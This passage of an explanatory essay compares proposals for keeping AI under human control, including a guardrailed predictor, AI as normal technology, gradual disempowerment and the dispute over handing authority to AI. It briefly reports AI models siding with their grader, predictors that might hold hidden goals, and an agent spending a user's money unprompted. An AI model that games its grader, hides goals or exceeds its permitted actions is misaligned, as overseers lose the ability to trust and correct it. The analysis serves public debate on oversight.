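Suppose the chance of some harm, p, is 0.1 per cent if the system does not answer and 1 per cent if it does. The log-odds are −6.9 and −4.6, so answering adds 2.3. If the operators have set the limit at 2, the system withholds the answer. A tenfold increase in a small risk can therefore exceed the limit even though the risk rises by less than one percentage point. People still have to decide which harms to check for and where to set the limit.

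### How safe is the predictor, and does it exist?

Bengio and colleagues prove an upper bound on the chance that training produces a dangerous predictor, which they define as one whose chance of causing a particular serious harm, despite the guardrail, is above a chosen limit:

chance of a dangerous predictor ≤ C × R

To find R, they group all possible predictors by fit to the data and take the largest share of dangerous ones in any group. C is the largest factor by which training could multiply that share. If R were one in a billion and C were 1,000, the chance of a dangerous predictor would be at most one in a million.

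Nobody has measured either number. Bengio and colleagues argue that R is tiny because a predictor would have to give false assurances consistently across many questions to bring about a complicated disaster, and few would do so by accident. They argue that C is small because nothing in the training rewards such behaviour. The experiments on OpenAI's o3, in which later versions sided more with their grader, give the second argument some support. But a predictor trained on human writing might still acquire something like a goal from learning to explain people who have goals. Bengio and colleagues acknowledge that a network could hold beliefs it never puts into words.

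The design is also unfinished. The 2026 paper states what the program that converts the text must achieve but gives no complete method. LawZero started in June 2025 with $40 million from donors and plans to demonstrate its first working products in 2027, according to Be Giant's *How to keep AI in check?*. Its immediate goal is a guardrail that companies could attach to existing models, as The Logic's *The small team in Montreal trying to save the world from AI* reports. In September 2026 LawZero (2026) announced up to C$300 million from Canada and Germany, which will help pay for computing and a new office in Berlin. Wiblin (2026), who interviewed Bengio, reports that critics doubt the approach would be as sound in practice as in theory and fear it will arrive too late to matter.

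A bigger objection is that anybody could turn the predictor into an agent, as developers did with chatbots. A programmer could ask it which of a thousand actions is most likely to make a company rich, carry out that action, and repeat. Bengio and colleagues accept that their proof covers only the predictor, not agents that people build with it or deliberate misuse, and LawZero's *An AI that Predicts but has no Hidden Agenda* (2026) says that the organisation is working on agents. They reply that such an agent's goal would at least be written in code that people can read, and that the guardrail could block its harmful actions. That is an improvement if the operator is careful, but someone who stole the predictor could remove the guardrail, so the plan still needs rules about who may use it, much like Aguirre's.

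### AI as an ordinary technology

Narayanan and Kapoor, in *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), doubt that people need a ban or a new kind of AI. They use "normal" to mean like electricity, which changed nearly everything, but over decades and through human institutions. Factories gained little from electric motors until owners rearranged the machines and retrained the workers. Narayanan and Kapoor expect AI to spread slowly for similar reasons, especially where mistakes are dangerous, and more and more jobs to consist of directing and checking it.

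On this view, control comes from many ordinary measures, such as audits, restricted permissions, fail-safes and monitoring, none of which has to be perfect. Narayanan and Kapoor prefer resilience, such as stronger defences for hospitals and banks, to bans, because they think governments could not keep AI from spreading and would concentrate it in a few hands by trying. Self-driving cars fit their account fairly well. Uber sold its self-driving division after one of its cars killed a pedestrian, and Cruise lost its Californian permits after one of its cars dragged a woman along the street. Waymo, which expanded more cautiously, now leads the American self-driving industry.

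An article in the newsletter Understanding AI similarly predicts that AI will make tactical decisions while people keep the strategic ones. A Waymo car chooses when to brake, and a military drone may choose its path, but generals will still decide what kinds of targets to attack. A reader objected that this assumes a limit to AI's intelligence. If AI also gives better strategic advice, generals will need a good reason to overrule it.

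The speed of adoption is the easiest part of the argument to check, and the record is mixed. Claude wrote more than 90 per cent of the contributions to Anthropic's code in September 2026, according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic chief denies wanting humans to ‘surrender’ free will to AI*. That happened within a few years, not decades. But software companies can adopt AI unusually easily because they can test code and undo most mistakes. Narayanan and Kapoor's forecast also covers hospitals and courts, which cannot do this. The risk is that fast adoption matters most at AI companies, because their code produces the next models.

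### Losing influence without a rebellion

Jan Kulveit and colleagues, in *Gradual Disempowerment* (2025), describe a danger that would remain even if every AI obeyed its owner. *The Risk of Gradual Disempowerment from AI*, a commentary, quotes their claim that small improvements could eventually disempower people "without any coordinated power-seeking". The argument runs as follows:

1. Companies and governments serve people partly because they need them as workers, customers, taxpayers and soldiers.
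2. AI gradually becomes a cheaper or better alternative in most of these roles.
3. Any company or government that refuses the alternative falls behind its competitors.
4. As institutions need people less, strikes, boycotts and refusals to obey lose their force.
5. People who have less money and influence are then less able to demand laws that would protect them.

This is takeover by dependence across a whole society, and it resembles the worry about steam engines in Butler's *Erewhon*. Oil-producing states are a partial precedent, because some governments funded by oil revenue need little tax from their citizens and consult them less. Norway is an exception, probably because it was a stable democracy before it found oil. The comparison suggests that people could keep their influence if they secured it in law while institutions still needed them.

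AI Impacts' *Argument for AI x-risk from loss of control through inferiority* includes the reply that people have not generally lost power by owning software that far outperforms them, even when it makes many decisions for them. Calculators, for example, have not disempowered accountants. But software has so far left plenty of work that only people could do, so these cases are little evidence of what would happen if that changed.

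None of the three proposals deals fully with this danger. Aguirre expects AI to displace much labour over a period of years even if governments ban the most powerful systems. An honest predictor without goals could also put economists and radiologists out of work. If Narayanan and Kapoor are right that adoption will be slow, people will have more time to adjust.

Obedient tools can also concentrate power. A dictator today needs officials who will sign orders and soldiers who will fire on crowds, and some refuse, but a perfectly controllable AI would obey. Aguirre recognises the danger of combining great ability with complete loyalty, and opposes letting everyone download the most powerful models, because users can remove the safeguards. He suggests publicly owned AI, a national fund that holds shares in AI companies and pays dividends to citizens, and personal assistants with a legal duty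 to serve their users. These might spread wealth more widely, but governments would have to create them against the wishes of some very rich companies. Requiring several governments to sign each chip's licence would make it harder for one of them to abuse the system, though they could still abuse it together.

### What people have chosen so far

In October 2025 the Future of Life Institute published a statement calling for a ban on developing superintelligence until there was "broad scientific consensus that it will be done safely and controllably" and strong public support. More than 130,000 people have signed it, including Bengio, the Apple co-founder Steve Wozniak and Steve Bannon, a former adviser to President Trump. The proposal is a conditional form of relinquishment, but it does not specify who would judge whether scientists agreed. The statement is not binding, and the leading companies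 have continued to train more powerful models.

On 30 November 2026 Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, announced in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* that the company had delayed training its next model by at least six weeks, to January, to improve security and alignment. He said that no incident had prompted the delay. Anthropic will also wait 14 days before using each new frontier model in research to make AI more capable. The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, estimated that the six-week delay would postpone dangerous capabilities by a median of only two to three days. Anthropic is continuing smaller experiments in the meantime, and its competitors have not agreed to stop. The delay is more useful as a precedent, because it shows that a leading company can pause without an accident or a law forcing it to.

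American voters have been blunter on a slightly different issue, data centres. On 3 November 2026 they voted on 41 local measures to restrict them, by CNBC's count, and sided against the industry in nearly all. The industry won only in Harwood, North Dakota. Opponents mainly complained about electricity bills, water and air pollution. *Anthropic CEO warns against handing human control over to AI* (Castro, 2026) cites a Reuters/Ipsos survey from earlier that year, which found that 57 per cent of Americans opposed a data centre in their own community.

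These votes are selective adoption by communities, much like Graubünden's ban on cars, and voters can enforce them because nobody can hide a data centre. But companies can build in the next county or abroad, and the voters can still use the AI that runs there. Local refusals will slow AI only if they become so common that companies run short of sites. They also don't determine whether AI stays a tool, since the same data centre can run a search engine or an autonomous agent.

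### The dispute over a handover

On 25 November 2026 the news site Axios reported that some Anthropic employees had come to think humanity will, and in many cases should, hand authority to superintelligent AI. Mills (2026), in *Rival AI leaders push back against Anthropic vision of surrendering human agency*, attributed this to unnamed people familiar with discussions inside the company. The employees reportedly reasoned that once AI can prevent disasters or cure diseases better than any person, refusing to let it decide would be irrational or even unethical.

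Mills also quoted Amodei's public remarks. In February, Amodei told The New York Times that where lives or safety were at stake, "we really want to turn it over" to AI. In 2024 he predicted that AI systems would lead research groups and be "ordering humans" around. But he also said there would be "many cases where we do want to stay in charge", even if people made worse decisions.

Rival executives had already attacked the idea without naming Anthropic. Alexandr Wang, who leads AI at Meta, wrote, "We should not be okay with a 'handover' of society to AI." Sam Altman of OpenAI called a cure for cancer in return for losing all control over the future "a terrible sales pitch", The Straits Times reported. Dean Ball, OpenAI's head of strategic futures, told Axios that people who work on AI safety very commonly expect a handover, though not all welcome it.

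Amodei replied the same day in a long post, which NDTV Profit printed in full. He called it "absurd" to suggest that he wanted people to surrender their free will. He wrote that autocrats have always claimed to decide faster and better than democracies, and that the case against them "applies word for word against governance by AI". He accused some rivals of repeating slogans such as "AI should be just a tool" while selling much the same products as Anthropic. According to *Amodei says he does not want to ‘surrender human free will’* (Constantin, 2026), Mustafa Suleyman, who runs Microsoft's AI division, agreed with the post. Axios stood by its report.

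Amodei is right that the companies' products are similar. OpenAI's Dots can spend a user's money without being prompted, despite Altman's statements about human control. But Amodei's opinion as chief executive does not refute a report about what employees think. He also did not explain his February remark about life-critical decisions, which is the hardest to reconcile with his reply.

### When tasks add up to governing

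In his reply, Amodei distinguishes AI governing society, which he calls a terrible idea, from AI completing a task, such as driving a car, designing a cancer drug or writing a program. He describes his view on tasks as mixed, and would consider limits where automation destroys jobs too quickly, where people cannot trust an AI's safety research, or where AI builds its own successors.

The distinction is clear at the extremes. Software that steers an ambulance is completing a task, while software that decides which of two patients gets the only ambulance is applying a rule about whose need comes first, and people ought to choose that rule. If officials wrote the rule and can change it, the software is still a tool. Suppose instead that the software works out its own rule from past cases, and officials keep using it because average waiting times fall. They haven't handed over the government,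 but they no longer know whom their service puts first.

Something close to this has happened with much simpler software. The Dutch tax authority used a program that treated foreign nationality as a sign of risk when it selected childcare benefit claims for checking. Officials then wrongly accused tens of thousands of parents of fraud and demanded their money back, ruining many families. The government resigned over the scandal in January 2021. The seemingly clerical task of choosing which claims to check had helped determine how the state treated its citizens. People made the worst decisions, though, and harsh laws were as much to blame as the program. Journalists, lawyers and members of parliament eventually exposed the injustice. They could do so because they understood benefit claims without the software's help.

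People can stay in control without approving every decision. Suppose an AI settles 200,000 claims a year and an inspector rechecks 5,000 of them at random. If 2 per cent of the decisions are wrong, the inspector should find about 100 mistakes, enough to notice a pattern. The inspector would probably miss an error that affects only two claims a year, because the chance of drawing at least one of them is about 5 per cent. Sampling more claims will not help if the inspector relies on the same AI to say which decisions were wrong.

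*How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) points out that control can also become nominal if people approve decisions they cannot evaluate, or depend on a system too much to use their power to shut it down. These are better signs that people have handed over control than the number of tasks AI performs. A city could automate its parking fines, bus timetables and street lighting and still govern itself, as long as officials set the aims and could run the services another way. A city that automated only its budget might no longer govern itself if councillors could not tell why the money was allocated as it was.

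Good performance makes this kind of handover more likely. *Cognitive Comparability and the Limits of Governance* (2026) argues that a more capable system would gradually displace human government as people saw it do better on one problem after another. It compares this with emergency powers, such as those of a Roman dictator, which tend to expand and become routine when checks on them weaken. The Romans normally limited a dictator to six months. A city could similarly give each automated decision an expiry date and require its staff to handle the work themselves for a while before renewing it. That would cost money and produce some worse decisions, a sacrifice Amodei accepts when he says that people should not trade self-determination for efficiency.

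The hardest case may be at Anthropic itself. Writing a piece of code is a task, but Claude now writes most of the code used to make the next Claude. In its IPO filing, quoted by The Straits Times, the company says that each new version "directly accelerates development of the next". Amodei wrote that Anthropic does not expect it to be safe for Claude to build successive models fully autonomously, without meaningful human supervision or understanding. He did not say how much of the work people would have to do, or understand, for their supervision to count as meaningful.
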